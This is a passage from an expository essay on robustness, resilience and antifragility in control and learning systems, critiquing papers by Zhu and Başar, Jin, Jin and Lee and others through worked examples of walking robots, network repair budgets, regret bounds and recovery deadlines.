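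Zhu and Başar divide events into elastic ones, which the system handles by recovering afterwards, and inelastic ones, which it must withstand. Many events could go in either class. The designer starts with a set of events $\{e_1, \dots, e_N\}$ and looks for the division with the lowest total cost over the system's period of operation.

Suppose that strong gusts knock a robot over 50 times a year and each fall costs €10, for a total of €500 a year. Wider feet that prevent these falls cost €200 a year, so gusts should be inelastic. Suppose also that the robot loses a leg once in 20 years, at a cost of €2,000 even with a good recovery, or €100 a year on average. Armour for the legs would cost €600 a year, so a lost leg should be elastic. Real cases are harder because one remedy can help with several events. A routine that finds a new gait after a lost leg may also help with a jammed motor, so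 the designer has to consider both events together.

However, this kind of calculation can only classify events in the set $\{e_1, \dots, e_N\}$. Zhu and Başar assign unforeseen events to resilience, which they call the last resort against unknown threats, because they see no other option. That is reasonable, but calling an event elastic in this sense only means that nobody prepared to withstand it, and the system may still fail to recover.

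The case for resilience also covers opponents who deceive, which Wiener called the Manichean devil. An attacker who learns that a grid can survive the loss of any one line will try to cut two, so publishing or leaking the uncertainty set (the range of disturbances the controller is designed to withstand) weakens the protection it offers. Zhu and Başar model this as a nonzero-sum game in which the attacker has its own aims, which the defender can't see, and the controller has to respond as the attack unfolds.

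### Whether to spend before or after a disaster

Zhu and Başar's most concrete case comes from earlier work on infrastructure by Chen, Touati and Zhu. A designer with a fixed budget can spend it on building and fortifying a network's links before a disruption, or hold some back to restore them afterwards. The best split depends on how severe she expects the disruption to be. If she expects a severe one, she should build the minimum network beforehand and save the rest of the budget for rebuilding. If she expects a mild one, she should spend most of the budget on a robust network and keep the rest for repairs, since users then get good service from the first day.

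For example, five towns need at least four links to stay connected, and an operator can afford ten links in total, before and after a disaster. If she builds all ten possible links at once, the towns stay connected after any three losses, but a flood that washes out every link leaves her with no network and no money. If she builds only four, she can afford six more after the flood, but losing any one link cuts off at least one town until she repairs the network.

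A ring of five links does fairly well in both cases. It keeps the towns connected if any one link fails, and it leaves enough money to rebuild the whole ring after the flood. The ring is worse than the full network if two or three links fail, because some towns lose their connection until the repairs are done. An operator who can't tell which kind of disaster to expect would probably still choose something like the ring.

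The rule depends on a forecast of an event's severity, though not its cause, which limits its use for black-swan events. An operator who has seen only mild storms will follow the rule correctly, build a robust network and have little in reserve when a flood comes. She could justify holding back a large reserve only if she expected a calamity without having seen one.

Recovery is also easier for the network than for the robot in one respect, because the repair money and crews are outside the network and the flood doesn't destroy them. A robot carries most of its means of recovery on board. It can't start to recover unless its processor, its battery, some sensors and enough of its legs survive the accident, so a machine in the field can be resilient only if engineers make such parts robust.

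Zhu and Başar agree that robustness and resilience complement each other, though in their two-mode model prevention becomes secondary when recovery is sufficiently certain. They call robustness a precursor to resilience because spare links installed to prevent an outage also help with rebuilding after one. They suggest designing the two together, alternately choosing the best design for each given the other. In a large system, the designer might make some subsystems robust and rely on recovery in others.

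They also warn that a system made of resilient parts may not be resilient as a whole. For example, two robots carrying a table can each recover from a stumble by stepping quickly to the side, but that step jerks the table and may knock the other robot over. Testing each robot alone would not reveal this problem.

### The stronger demand for antifragility

A resilient system returns to an acceptable level of performance, but some writers want systems that end up better than before. Nassim Taleb coined "antifragile" for things that gain from shocks and disorder, and *Preparing for Black Swans* (Jin, 2024) proposes antifragility as a goal for machine learning. The paper's examples include vaccination, muscles that grow through exercise, and forests that benefit from small deliberate fires. These are analogies, so the case for antifragile controllers depends on what "antifragile" means for a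 controller.

Jin bases his definition on regret, a standard measure in the study of repeated decisions. At each step $t$ the controller chooses an action $a_t$ and suffers a loss $\ell_t(a_t)$. Dynamic regret is the controller's total loss minus the total loss of another sequence of actions $u_1, \dots, u_T$, which may change over time:

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(a_t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(u_t)$$

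Suppose a robot adjusts its lean as the slope of the ground changes, and its loss is the amount it wobbles. Over an hour, its total loss is 120. Someone who knew every slope in advance could have chosen a sequence of leans with a total loss of 100, so the robot's dynamic regret is 20. Static regret instead compares the robot with the best single lean held for the whole hour. If that lean has a total loss of 150, the robot's static regret is −30, which looks excellent but doesn't show that the robot could have reduced its loss by another 20.

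The definition also needs a measure of volatility. One option is path length, which adds up the changes in the comparison sequence:

$$V_T = \sum_{t=2}^{T} \rho(u_t, u_{t-1})$$

where $\rho$ is a distance. If the best lean changes by 2 degrees on ten occasions, the path length is 20 degrees.

Jin calls a system antifragile of order $K$ if

$$R_T = h(V_T)$$

for every comparison sequence that stays constant within each block of $K$ steps. The function $h$ must be non-negative and strictly concave, and it must not exceed $V_T$ itself. Strictly concave means that the curve keeps bending downwards, so each additional unit of volatility adds less regret than the one before. The order describes how much time the controller has between changes. With $K = 100$, the best lean can change only once every 100 steps, which leaves time to notice and adjust. With $K = 1$, it can change at every step, and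 Jin observes that success would amount to perfect prediction.

### Does the controller gain from volatility?

Under this definition, more volatility never lowers regret. Suppose $h(b) < h(a)$ for some $b > a$. Then $h$ slopes downwards on average between $a$ and $b$, and because it is concave, it must fall at least as steeply everywhere after $b$. It would eventually drop below zero, which the definition forbids. Over a limited range of volatility, $h$ could fall without becoming negative, but a system that keeps working in a changing environment accumulates volatility without limit.

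The function $h(V) = \sqrt{1 + V} - 1$ meets all the conditions. A volatility of 8 gives a regret of 2, and a volatility of 80 gives a regret of 8, so regret per unit of volatility falls from 0.25 to 0.1. This fall is the only benefit that the definition guarantees. The definition describes a controller that gets better at handling change as it meets more of it. That would be very useful, but most people would call it learning to adapt, which is weaker than gaining from disorder.

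In fairness to Jin, total loss could still fall if volatile conditions offer better opportunities, because regret measures only the distance from the comparison sequence. A glider can gain height from rising air, for instance, but that gain comes from the weather, and any competent controller could get it. The formula above is also concave. If it applies separately to two periods, volatilities of 0 and 80 give a total regret of 8, while 40 in each period gives about 10.8. A controller of this kind therefore has less regret under occasional upheaval than under steady change of the same total size, which is at least related to Taleb's idea.

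One of Jin's engineering examples shows how much the definition differs from the ordinary meaning of the word. Early steam engines ran more reliably when engineers added small random movements, which kept parts from sticking. But an error curve that falls as disorder increases can't satisfy the definition, because a non-negative concave function on an unlimited range never falls.

### Known limits on regret

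Even the weaker property may be out of reach in general. Mathematicians have proved lower bounds on dynamic regret, meaning amounts of regret that no algorithm can avoid in the worst case. Jin reports one by Zhang and colleagues, which is proportional to

$$\sqrt{T(1 + V_T)}$$

With $T = 10{,}000$ steps, this expression is about 1,005 when volatility is 100 and about 10,000 when volatility is 10,000. For a fixed number of steps, the bound therefore grows more slowly than volatility. But if the environment keeps changing at a steady rate, $V_T$ grows in proportion to $T$. The bound then grows in proportion to both, so the bound per unit of volatility stops falling. Another bound, by Baby and Wang, is proportional to $V_T^{2/3} T^{1/3}$ and gives the same result.

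Jin acknowledges these bounds but replies that they rely on unusually hostile environments. Some of the proofs place the best action at random, so the past doesn't help predict it. Physical environments have more structure. For example, a robot may walk on only four kinds of ground. Once it has learned to handle each of them, a change hurts its performance only for the few steps it needs to recognise the new surface. Jin notes that regret can grow slowly when there are a limited number of hidden conditions like these, even if the environment switches between them often. More frequent sensor readings can also make changes easier to predict.

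This reply works for gravel and grass, but it gives up much of what made antifragility attractive. Jin himself warns that assuming smooth or predictable change may exclude surprises from the model. If a robot has learned four conditions, losing a leg is a fifth. Assuming a limited number of conditions in effect defines another uncertainty set, so a guarantee based on that assumption is open to the objection that supporters of resilience make against robust control.

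### Regret that falls over time

Jin and Lee (2025), in *Position*, use a different definition, to which the argument about concave functions doesn't apply. They compare the performance of the policy people actually use with that of the best possible policy in the true environment. Let $\Delta_t$ be this gap during round $t$, averaged over the policies tried in that round. After $T$ rounds, the regret is

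$$\mathcal{R}(T) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Delta_t$$

A system is antifragile if this average falls as $T$ increases, apart from random fluctuations, and fragile if it rises. In the simplest version, the comparison is always with the true environment, but Jin and Lee also allow a comparison with the best model people could feasibly build.

Jin and Lee's process has a fast loop and a slow loop. In the fast loop, engineers improve the policy within their current model of the world. In the slow loop, they revise the model after new events reveal what it lacked. For the robot, the fast loop is training in a simulator, and the slow loop is adding five-legged robots to the simulator after a robot first loses a leg. Jin and Lee hold that black-swan events are inevitable, and they expect a system without a working slow loop to accumulate weaknesses.

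This is sensible engineering practice, but it is a very broad definition. It doesn't require shocks, so a robot that improves through ordinary practice on a quiet floor would count as antifragile. An average can also keep falling after improvement stops. If the gaps in four rounds are 10, 2, 2 and 2, the averages are 10, 6, 4.67 and 4. A system that was perfect from the start would not qualify, because its regret would stay at zero.

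The robot in this scheme also improves partly because people enlarge the uncertainty set after each accident, which defenders of robustness already recommend. Jin and Lee want to go beyond such patching to a system that generalises from one failure to related ones, perhaps automatically. They concede that the lower bounds rule out perfect avoidance of black swans, and they say that designing methods that reliably shrink the gap is still an open problem.

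### The charge of recklessness

Both papers address the objection that safety-critical machines should not be exposed to shocks in the hope that they will improve. Jin wants measured exposure within safety constraints, with failures that the system can recover from and robust controls as a safety net. He recommends simulations and small-scale tests, starting with low-risk parts of a system. Jin and Lee add gradual rollouts, in which an update first goes to a small group of users or to uses where failure matters little.

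Jin also acknowledges difficulties with deliberately stressing a system. Regulations may forbid it. It is hard to find a level of stress that is safe but still enough for the system to learn from. In connected systems, a shock to one part can have unexpected effects elsewhere. He accepts that controlled experiments may be impossible for some critical systems.

These precautions answer the charge of recklessness reasonably well, but they again require anticipation, because engineers can permit only recoverable failures if they know beforehand which failures are recoverable. A simulator is safe partly because it contains only the physics that somebody put into it. Simulating faults is still worthwhile because random combinations of them can surprise the designers.

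Jin's better suggestion is to learn from disturbances that occur anyway, which he thinks may already provide ample material. If a robot slips on an unfamiliar surface and catches itself, its logs record a condition that the simulator didn't include, and nobody had to create extra danger to get that data. Engineers can add the surface to the next round of training. This approach is less useful for events that rarely have near misses, such as the sudden loss of a leg.

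## Can the event be anticipated?

If no robot has ever come close to losing a leg, the logs contain no warning of it, and an engineer has to think of the accident unprompted. Advocates of resilience assume that engineers will miss some damaging events however hard they try to anticipate them. People who say that nobody could have anticipated an event may mean that nobody could have calculated its probability, that nobody could have named it, or that the designers could have named it but ignored it or gave it too little weight.

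An event may be unforeseen because its probability is unknown, because the designer neglected it, or because nobody can name it. The designer can prepare for an event of unknown probability, because the minimax rule of robust control doesn't use probabilities, but she can't tell whether the preparation is worthwhile. If she neglected an event, she can account for it once someone points it out. But she can't include an event in the uncertainty set if nobody can name it, so the case for resilience is strongest for these events.

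### Estimating the probability of rare events

Tests are a poor way to measure very small probabilities. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, use "black swan" for any rare but catastrophic failure. They explain that such failures can be absent from tests and still occur in use, where a system usually meets far more situations. Suppose a robot's hip joint seizes once in 100,000 hours of walking on average. A 10,000-hour test has about a 90% chance of finishing without a seizure, but a fleet of 200 robots that each walk 5,000 hours a year will have about ten seizures a year. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than one in 100,000 hours, testers would need about 300,000 hours of walking without a seizure.

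The claim by Matthiesen and colleagues that science can't compute the probabilities of the rarest events is too pessimistic when such an event is an extreme value of something that engineers already measure. Extreme-value statistics lets them extrapolate from large values to larger ones. The engineer picks a high threshold $h$, collects every measurement above it and fits a curve to the excesses. Under fairly general conditions, the chance that a measurement $X$ above the threshold exceeds it by more than $y$ is approximately

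$$P(X > h + y \mid X > h) \approx \left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

where $\sigma$ sets the scale of the excesses and $\xi$ describes how slowly the chance falls as $y$ grows. Suppose that gusts exceed 20 metres per second ten times a year and that $\sigma$ is 2 metres per second. If $\xi$ is close to 0, a gust above 30 metres per second comes about once in 15 years. If $\xi$ is 0.2, it comes about once in 3 years. A few years of data may not be enough to tell these two values apart. But a designer who knows that the answer is probably somewhere between 3 and 15 years is much better off than one who treats it as unknowable.

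This method doesn't help with a lost leg, because there are no smaller leg losses to extrapolate from. Matthiesen and colleagues point out that engineers can give rare events extra weight during training, but only if the training data includes them.

The physicist Didier Sornette is more optimistic about predicting extremes. He uses the term "dragon kings" for events that are larger than a curve fitted to smaller events would suggest, because a separate mechanism produces them. That mechanism may be a feedback that builds over time and so gives some warning. In a power grid, for example, one failed line can overload the next, so operators can watch for conditions that allow such a cascade, such as many lines running close to their limits at once.

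Where dragon kings exist, extrapolating from small failures underestimates the largest ones. This makes extreme-value statistics less reliable but doesn't rule out other ways of anticipating failures. The practical difficulty is false alarms. Suppose a cascade threatens on one day in 1,000, and a warning system catches 90% of those days but also raises the alarm on 1% of ordinary days. Only about one alarm in twelve would be genuine. That is good enough if operators respond by reducing the load for an hour, but not if they cut off a city. Warning signs also appear only when a danger builds up, whereas a dog can grab a robot's leg with almost no notice.

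### Events that designers neglect

Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) propose in *A Black Swan Hypothesis* that a black swan can arise even in an environment whose rules never change, because people misjudge how likely an event is and how much harm it will do. Writers on black swans usually attribute them to changes in the environment.

Their main example is the bankruptcy of the investment bank Lehman Brothers. They say that only investors' perception of the bank changed in the final 72 hours, while its capacity to absorb losses stayed the same. This is a poor example of an unchanging environment, because a bank depends on its lenders' confidence and can fail when they lose it. A clearer case is the death of Victor Prather, who rode a balloon to 113,720 feet on 4 May 1961 to test a space suit. The test went well, but after landing in the sea he opened his faceplate for fresh air. He then slipped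 into the water during the rescue and drowned when his suit filled, a danger that could have been predicted without new science.

Lee and colleagues describe misjudgement with two distortion functions based on cumulative prospect theory, a psychological theory of how people weigh gains, losses and chances. The value distortion $u$ turns a real reward into the reward that people perceive. It makes small losses feel larger than they are and can make large losses feel smaller. For example, the function $u(R) = -10\sqrt{|R|}$ for losses fits their conditions and makes a €25 loss feel like €50, but a €10,000 loss feel like only €1,000. The probability distortion $w$ turns real probabilities into perceived ones and makes rare losses seem less likely than they are.

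A state and action together form a black swan of this kind if they meet two conditions:

$$u(R) - R > C \quad \text{for a loss } R < 0$$

$$\text{perceived probability} = 0, \quad \text{but} \quad 0 < \text{true probability} < \eta$$

where $C$ is a large threshold and $\eta$ a small one. Suppose that a robot loses a leg on one outing in 1,000 at a real cost of €10,000. Its designers treat the cost as €1,000, and their simulator never removes a leg. With $C$ at €5,000 and $\eta$ at 1%, the accident is a black swan, even if nothing about the yard has changed in years.

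The psychology behind $w$ is less secure than the mathematics. Lee and colleagues illustrate prospect theory with people who overrate a rare loss, paying a premium of 15 to avoid a 1% chance of losing 1,000, although the expected loss is only 10. Under the paper's own definitions, people underrate rare losses and would refuse this insurance. Both errors occur in practice. Lee and colleagues cite workers in dangerous jobs who underestimate the risk of accidents because they have never seen one, and news coverage that leads people to overestimate the risk of plane crashes. Designers who have never seen a leg come off probably underestimate that risk, as the workers do.

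More data won't correct a misjudgement if the data pass through the same distortion. Lee and colleagues prove that, as observations accumulate, people's estimate of a policy's value converges to its value in the distorted world. The difference between the distorted and real values remains, and under certain conditions it has a lower bound that grows with the distortion. Similarly, a force sensor that never reads above 100 newtons will record every 500-newton kick as 100, even if a million readings make the average very precise.

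Engineers can replace such a sensor, and people can correct a misjudgement. In the theory, the set of black swans shrinks to nothing as people's perception improves. This weakens the case for resilience, because if many disasters come from neglect, accident records from other teams and reviews by outsiders could prevent some of them. A team might achieve more by spending its repair money on finding out what its designers have overlooked.

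However, this argument covers only events that someone can name. Lee and colleagues assume that people's model contains every state of the real world. They include states people are unaware of by giving them a zero probability of being reached. This is mathematically convenient, but a team can't give a five-legged robot a probability above zero until someone has thought of it.

Whether an environment is "unchanging" also depends on the time scale. Lee and colleagues show that any black swan counts as one in an unchanging environment over a short enough interval, which may be a single step. The holes and dogs in a yard may stay the same for an afternoon but not for a year, so a team that corrects its model in spring may need to correct it again in autumn.

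### When a misjudgement leads to a bad decision

A wrong probability does harm only if it changes what the robot does. Suppose a robot can cross a yard directly or take a detour. The detour makes it late, which carries a penalty of 15. The direct route has no penalty if all goes well, but there is a 1% chance that the robot loses a leg, which carries a penalty of 2,000. The expected penalty of the direct route is therefore 20, and the robot should take the detour. If the designers estimate the chance at 0.5%, they get an expected penalty of 10, and the robot takes the direct route. If they estimate it at 0.8%, they get 16, and the robot still takes the detour.

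Lee and colleagues investigate how complicated a problem must be before such errors matter. They prove that distortion never changes the best action in a one-step problem, because the action with the highest real reward also has the highest distorted reward. They report the same result for problems with two states, because an action is better the more likely it is to lead to the good state, and distortion keeps the probabilities in order. With three states and two steps, distorted probabilities can change the best policy even if people judge every reward correctly. The yard is an example, with the outcomes "on time", "late" and "broken".

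The two-state proof assumes that no reward arrives before the last step. Suppose instead that the battery charge used on the detour reduces the robot's reward as it walks. Then the problem needs only two states, "intact" and "broken", and an estimate of 0.5% still leads to the wrong route. So a misjudgement can do harm in even simpler problems than the theorem suggests.

Jin and Lee, who both worked on the earlier paper, restate these results in terms of a "robustness gap". Let $V(\pi)$ be the real value of a policy and $\hat V(\pi)$ its value in the designers' model. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy in reality and $\pi^\dagger$ the best one in the model, which the designers will choose. The gap is

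$$\Delta = V(\pi^*) - V(\pi^\dagger)$$

In the yard, the gap is 5 if the designers believe the 0.5% estimate. Jin and Lee state that there is no gap with two states or one step. They also state that with at least three states and two steps, any environment has a possible distorted model whose best policy is catastrophic in reality. This can't be true of every environment, since no policy is worse than another if all actions have the same result. Lee and colleagues proved only that the best policies differ in some environments.

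Jin and Lee also derive a minimum size for the gap from three conditions:

- The designers judge the truly best policy fairly accurately: $|V(\pi^*) - \hat V(\pi^*)| \le \varepsilon$.
- They badly misjudge the policy they choose: $|V(\pi^\dagger) - \hat V(\pi^\dagger)| \ge c$.
- In their model, the chosen policy is only slightly better than the truly best one: $\hat V(\pi^\dagger) - \hat V(\pi^*) \le \delta$.

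If $c > \delta + \varepsilon$, then

$$\Delta \ge c - (\delta + \varepsilon)$$

To see why, split the gap into three differences:

$$\Delta = \big[V(\pi^*) - \hat V(\pi^*)\big] + \big[\hat V(\pi^*) - \hat V(\pi^\dagger)\big] + \big[\hat V(\pi^\dagger) - V(\pi^\dagger)\big]$$

The first bracket is at least $-\varepsilon$ and the second at least $-\delta$. If the designers are too optimistic about the chosen policy, the third is at least $c$, and adding the three gives the bound.

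The designers also can't underestimate the chosen policy's real value by $c$ or more. The conditions seem to allow this, and Jin and Lee's proof doesn't treat the case separately, but optimality rules it out. The chosen policy is the best in the designers' model, so $\hat V(\pi^\dagger) \ge \hat V(\pi^*) \ge V(\pi^*) - \varepsilon$. If its real value were at least $c$ above $\hat V(\pi^\dagger)$, it would be at least $c - \varepsilon$ above $V(\pi^*)$, which is impossible because $c$ is larger than $\varepsilon$ and no policy has a higher real value than $\pi^*$.

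For example, let $c = 10$, $\delta = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, and suppose the truly best policy is worth 100. The designers value it at between 99 and 101, so they value their chosen policy at between 99 and 103. If they overvalue the chosen policy by at least 10, its real value is at most 93, so the gap is at least 7. They cannot undervalue it by 10, because its real value would then be at least 109, more than the best policy can achieve.

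The bound is correct, but it assumes much of what it is meant to show, which is that the designers badly misjudge their chosen policy. Jin and Lee justify this assumption by linking $c$ to the probability of the neglected event multiplied by the size of the distortion. Ignoring constants, an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 and a harm misjudged by 50,000 gives $c = 5$, so the gap is at least 2 with the same $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$. If the probability is instead 1 in a million, $c$ is only 0.05 and the bound no longer applies. For very rare events, the bound guarantees a gap only if the harm is misjudged by an enormous amount.

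Jin and Lee conclude that black swans are inevitable in sufficiently complex systems. Their theorems show only that harmful distortions exist, not that a particular team's model contains one. Their definition also counts any large gap as a black swan, so a robot that falls every day because its designers misjudged the floor's friction would qualify, although nothing rare has happened to it.

The conclusion also rests partly on evidence about people. Researchers disagree about extreme risks, so at least one side must be wrong, though this doesn't tell us which teams are wrong. Better evidence comes from attacks on machine learning systems, which have repeatedly worked after experts had thought them unlikely or impractical. This history gives good reason to expect more surprises wherever clever opponents are looking for weaknesses, but it is weaker evidence about systems that nobody is trying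 to break, such as a warehouse robot.

Jin and Lee add that events expected once in a decade are almost certain over long periods. A 10% yearly chance does become about 96% over 30 years, but an event with such a well-known frequency belongs in the specification.

### Learning from data that lack the event

Matthiesen and colleagues explain why ordinary machine learning prepares poorly for rare events, named or not. Training minimises the average loss over all situations. Let $D$ be the situations that a rare event leads to, and let $p$ be their total probability. They prove that this part of the average disappears as the event becomes rarer:

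$$\int_D L(\omega, \theta)\, \mathbb{P}(d\omega) \to 0 \quad \text{as } p \to 0$$

where $L$ is the loss in situation $\omega$ for a controller with parameters $\theta$. For example, if mishandling a lost leg costs 1,000 and has a probability of one in a million, it adds 0.001 to the average. A change that lowers the everyday loss by 0.01 will then improve the average even if it ruins the response to a lost leg.

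The proof keeps the loss fixed while the probability shrinks. If designers raise the penalty for mishandling a lost leg to a billion, the event adds 1,000 to the average loss, and training will concentrate on it. Matthiesen and colleagues doubt that designers can generally correct the penalty this way, because they can't compute the event's probability. But designers can make training cover an event without knowing its true probability by including it more often than it really happens, as the engineers did when they gave each training case for the power-flow networks a 10% chance of a missing line.

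To add rare events to a controller's training data, designers have to know which events to include. A million random samples have about a 90% chance of missing an event with a probability of one in ten million. Matthiesen and colleagues call it futile to generate artificial data to cover unknown unknowns, which is surely right for an event that nobody has imagined.

Failure search can still reduce the number of such events. An algorithm controls the disturbances in a simulator, measures how close the robot came to falling in each run, and varies the worst runs to find worse ones. Engineers need to put the disturbances and faults into the simulator, but they don't need to think of the failures these can cause. Twenty kinds of disturbance and fault can form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, more than most teams will consider one by one. An engineer may list a wet ramp, a delayed sensor reading and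 a weak battery without realising that together they tip the robot over.

Simulation can also estimate how often such failures will happen. Suppose that a strong gust occurs on one outing in 1,000. An engineer can make the simulator produce one in half of its runs, then count each failure in a gust as 0.002 of a failure (0.001 divided by 0.5). If 100 out of 10,000 runs end in such failures, the estimated rate is 1 in 50,000. With gusts at their natural frequency, 10,000 runs would probably have produced no such failure. The estimate's accuracy depends on the simulator and on the engineer's figure for how often gusts occur. A search also can't find failures caused by losing a leg if the simulator doesn't model that loss.

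Redundancy protects against causes of failure that nobody has identified only if the redundant parts don't fail together. Clymer and colleagues give the example of a car with an independent brake at each wheel, which can still stop if one cable snaps. If each brake fails on one trip in 1,000 and the failures are independent, all four fail together on one trip in a trillion. But if road salt corrodes all four cables at once on one trip in a million, losing all four brakes to salt is a million times more likely than losing them to independent failures. For AI systems that check one another, Clymer and colleagues propose listing the possible shared causes and showing that each is unlikely. They concede that it is hard to know whether such a list is complete.

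### What a repair method has to anticipate

Learned repair methods also depend on past data. A recovery policy trained on the falls of six-legged robots has not been trained on a five-legged one, and neither has the walking policy. Matthiesen and colleagues conclude that online learning is the only statistical method that can cope with the events they have in mind. Online learning requires the system to try actions in the changed environment, and some of them will be mistakes. For example, a phone network might drop a call at a critical moment of a disaster while it tries an unreliable setting. The system also needs feedback after the event that distinguishes good actions from bad ones.

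Earlier learning helps only if the event leaves some relationships intact. Matthiesen and colleagues express this as a requirement that some features of the observations predict the next observation in the same way before and after the event. For the robot, one such relationship might be how an undamaged leg responds to its motor. If nothing carried over, the robot would have to learn to walk from scratch.

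They also use the No Free Lunch theorem, which says roughly that no learning method beats another when averaged over all possible problems. They infer that a controller that was optimal before the event is unlikely to be optimal afterwards. This is plausible after severe damage, but the theorem only weakly supports it, because accidents are not a random sample of all possible problems. A five-legged robot obeys the same mechanics as a six-legged one, so a repair method has something to build on.

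Even if the designer of a repair method doesn't have to anticipate the accident, she has to choose in advance a measure of performance that still works after the damage. If the robot estimates its speed from the movements of its joints, the estimate may stay high while the robot lies on its back and kicks. She also has to decide which actions the robot may try, for example by choosing which walking behaviours to store before deployment.

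A designer can choose which gaits to store in a six-legged robot by working through the possible kinds of damage. If each leg can work, jam or come off, there are 12 conditions with one damaged leg and 60 with two. A robot that tries its stored gaits and keeps the fastest doesn't need to identify which of these 72 conditions it is in. But its designer still assumes that at least one stored gait works in that condition, and that the robot will last long enough to find it.

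## Is there time and room to recover?

If a robot tips over before it finds a working gait, having one in memory doesn't help. We can estimate how much fast repair helps from a long-run average, and see when repair comes too late by following a single failure step by step.

### How often it fails and how fast it recovers

Zhu and Başar's two-mode model allows a simple calculation. Let $p$ be the chance that a working system fails in one step, and $q$ the chance that a failed system recovers in one step. Over a long period, recoveries are as frequent as failures, so the share of time $F$ that the system spends in failure satisfies $(1-F)\,p = F\,q$. This gives

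$$F = \frac{p}{p+q}$$

With $p = 0.001$ and $q = 0.1$, the system works for 1,000 steps on average and then needs 10 steps to recover, so the fraction of time it spends in failure, $F$, is 0.99%. Halving $p$ or doubling $q$ reduces $F$ equally, to 0.50%, because $F$ depends only on the ratio of $q$ to $p$. A designer who cares only about time out of service should therefore make whichever improvement is easier.

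Zhu and Başar's claim that reliable recovery makes prevention secondary depends on every failure being recoverable. Suppose instead that a share $f$ of failures are final, as when a robot falls into a canal. The expected time until the final loss is

$$T = \frac{1}{f p} + \frac{1-f}{f q}$$

where the first term is time at work and the second is time in repair. If 1% of failures are final, the system fails 100 times on average, and it recovers from 99 of those failures. That makes 100 working periods of 1,000 steps and 99 repairs of 10 steps, or about 101,000 steps in total.

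| Change | Share of time in failure, if none are final | Expected steps to final loss, if some are |
|---|---|---|
| None ($p = 0.001$, $q = 0.1$, $f = 0.01$) | 0.99% | 100,990 |
| Halve $p$ | 0.50% | 200,990 |
| Double $q$ | 0.50% | 100,495 |
| Halve $f$ | 0.99% | 201,990 |

Doubling the speed of repair now makes almost no difference. It even brings the final loss slightly closer, because the system returns to dangerous work a little sooner. Halving the share of failures that are final helps about as much as halving the number of failures. Supporters of resilience should therefore care at least as much about making failures survivable, for example by giving the robot a waterproof case, as about repairing them quickly.

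The model also assumes that $q$ stays the same however long a failure lasts, but many real failures get worse while the controller is selecting a response. Zhu and Başar suggest adding modes for the stages of a failure and giving each mode its own physics. The control rule then becomes $u = \mu(x, \theta)$, where $\theta$ is the current mode and $x$ is the state. To use this rule, the controller has to identify $\theta$, which takes time.

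### A plant that runs away

Consider a plant with a single state $x$, such as how far a robot leans from upright:

$$x' = 1.2\,x + b\,u, \qquad |u| \le 1$$

Here $x'$ is the state one step later, $u$ is the command and $b$ is the strength of the actuator, which is normally 1. Without control, the lean grows by 20% a step. The controller sets $u = -1.2x$, which removes a small lean in a single step when $b = 1$. For other strengths, this rule gives $x' = 1.2\,(1-b)\,x$ as long as the command stays within its limit. The lean then shrinks if $b$ is between about 0.17 and 1.83, so the controller is robust to an actuator losing four fifths of its strength.

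Now a fault cuts $b$ to 0.1. The old rule gives $x' = 1.08x$, so the lean grows by 8% a step. A different rule could still save the robot by using full effort, $u = -1$. The next state is then $1.2x - 0.1$, which is smaller than $x$ only if $x$ is below 0.5.

The recoverable set contains the states from which some available sequence of actions leads back to acceptable operation. For this plant, the fault shrinks the set from $|x| < 5$ to $|x| < 0.5$. The plant and the actuator determine this set, so no controller can bring the robot back from outside it, however well it was trained or however fast it learns.

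De Lara (2017), in *A Mathematical Framework for Resilience*, gives a general version of this idea. He calls a state resilient if some strategy, using only information available at the time, leads from it to an acceptable pattern of behaviour. When the requirements are on the state, recovery time ends once the system becomes acceptable and stays so, and is infinite if that never happens. By this measure, a robot that stands up and immediately falls again has not recovered. One version requires the strategy to work for every shock in a set the designer chooses beforehand, so a guarantee of recovery also depends on an uncertainty set.

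Suppose the fault occurs when $x = 0.3$. Under the old rule, the lean reaches 0.476 after six steps and 0.514 after seven, so the controller must switch to full effort by step 6. If it switches at once, the robot is almost upright after five steps. If it waits until step 6, it needs another 17 steps, and one disturbance of 0.03 at the start of the recovery could push the robot out of the recoverable set. A sensible designer would therefore set the deadline earlier, even though recovery is still possible at step 6.

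### Finding the fault before the deadline

Without noise, the controller can measure the damage in one step. Rearranging the plant equation gives

$$b = \frac{x' - 1.2\,x}{u}$$

At $x = 0.3$ the old rule sets $u = -0.36$, and the next state is 0.324. The formula then gives $(0.324 - 0.36)/(-0.36) = 0.1$, with five steps to spare.

With noise, each estimate is wrong by the size of the random disturbance divided by $u$. A weak command gives a poor estimate because its effect is hard to tell from a gust. Combining several steps reduces the standard error to

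$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sum u^2}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the disturbances. Suppose the controller keeps its old rule until it is about 95% confident that $b$ is below 0.17, where that rule stops working. If $\sigma$ is 0.02, it needs three steps of data, which is soon enough. If $\sigma$ is 0.05, it needs nine, and by then the robot is past saving. These counts ignore the effect of the disturbances on the lean itself, which could make the deadline earlier or later.

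But the controller can switch to full effort at the first sign of trouble instead of waiting for a diagnosis. The larger command makes the fault detectable sooner. Even with $\sigma = 0.05$, three steps are enough to diagnose it, and by then the robot is already moving back towards upright. A false alarm would do little harm in this example, because with a healthy actuator, one full push from 0.3 would overshoot to −0.64, well inside the healthy recoverable set.

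Acting first is riskier if the fault could have reversed the actuator, so that $b = -0.1$. If it did, a full push in the usual direction takes the lean from 0.3 to 0.46, and a second takes it to 0.652. The robot can recover from one such mistake but not two. Any repair method that learns by trial and error has a similar limit on how many mistakes it can make.

A designer who prefers robustness could use the fixed rule $u = -2.1x$, which doesn't require diagnosing the fault. With the weakened actuator, the lean shrinks by 1% a step, so the robot recovers slowly from any lean below 0.5. But in normal operation the robot rocks from side to side, and each swing is only 10% smaller than the last. The rule also fails if the actuator is more than about 5% stronger than normal. For this plant, no fixed multiple of $x$ can handle strengths that differ by more than a factor of 11, so the controller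 would have to change its rule if the fault could cut $b$ from 1 to 0.05.

### Control left after a fault

A broken actuator may act without a command, unlike a weakened one, which still responds to its commands. In July 2021, a software failure fired the thrusters of the Nauka module after it had docked with the International Space Station. *Resilience of Linear Systems to Partial Loss of Control Authority* (Bouvier and Ornik, 2022) reports that the station lost control of its orientation for 45 minutes. *Understanding resilience* (Bouvier, 2023) gives 15 minutes and adds that the station turned through 540 degrees. Other thrusters pushed against Nauka's until the module ran out of fuel.

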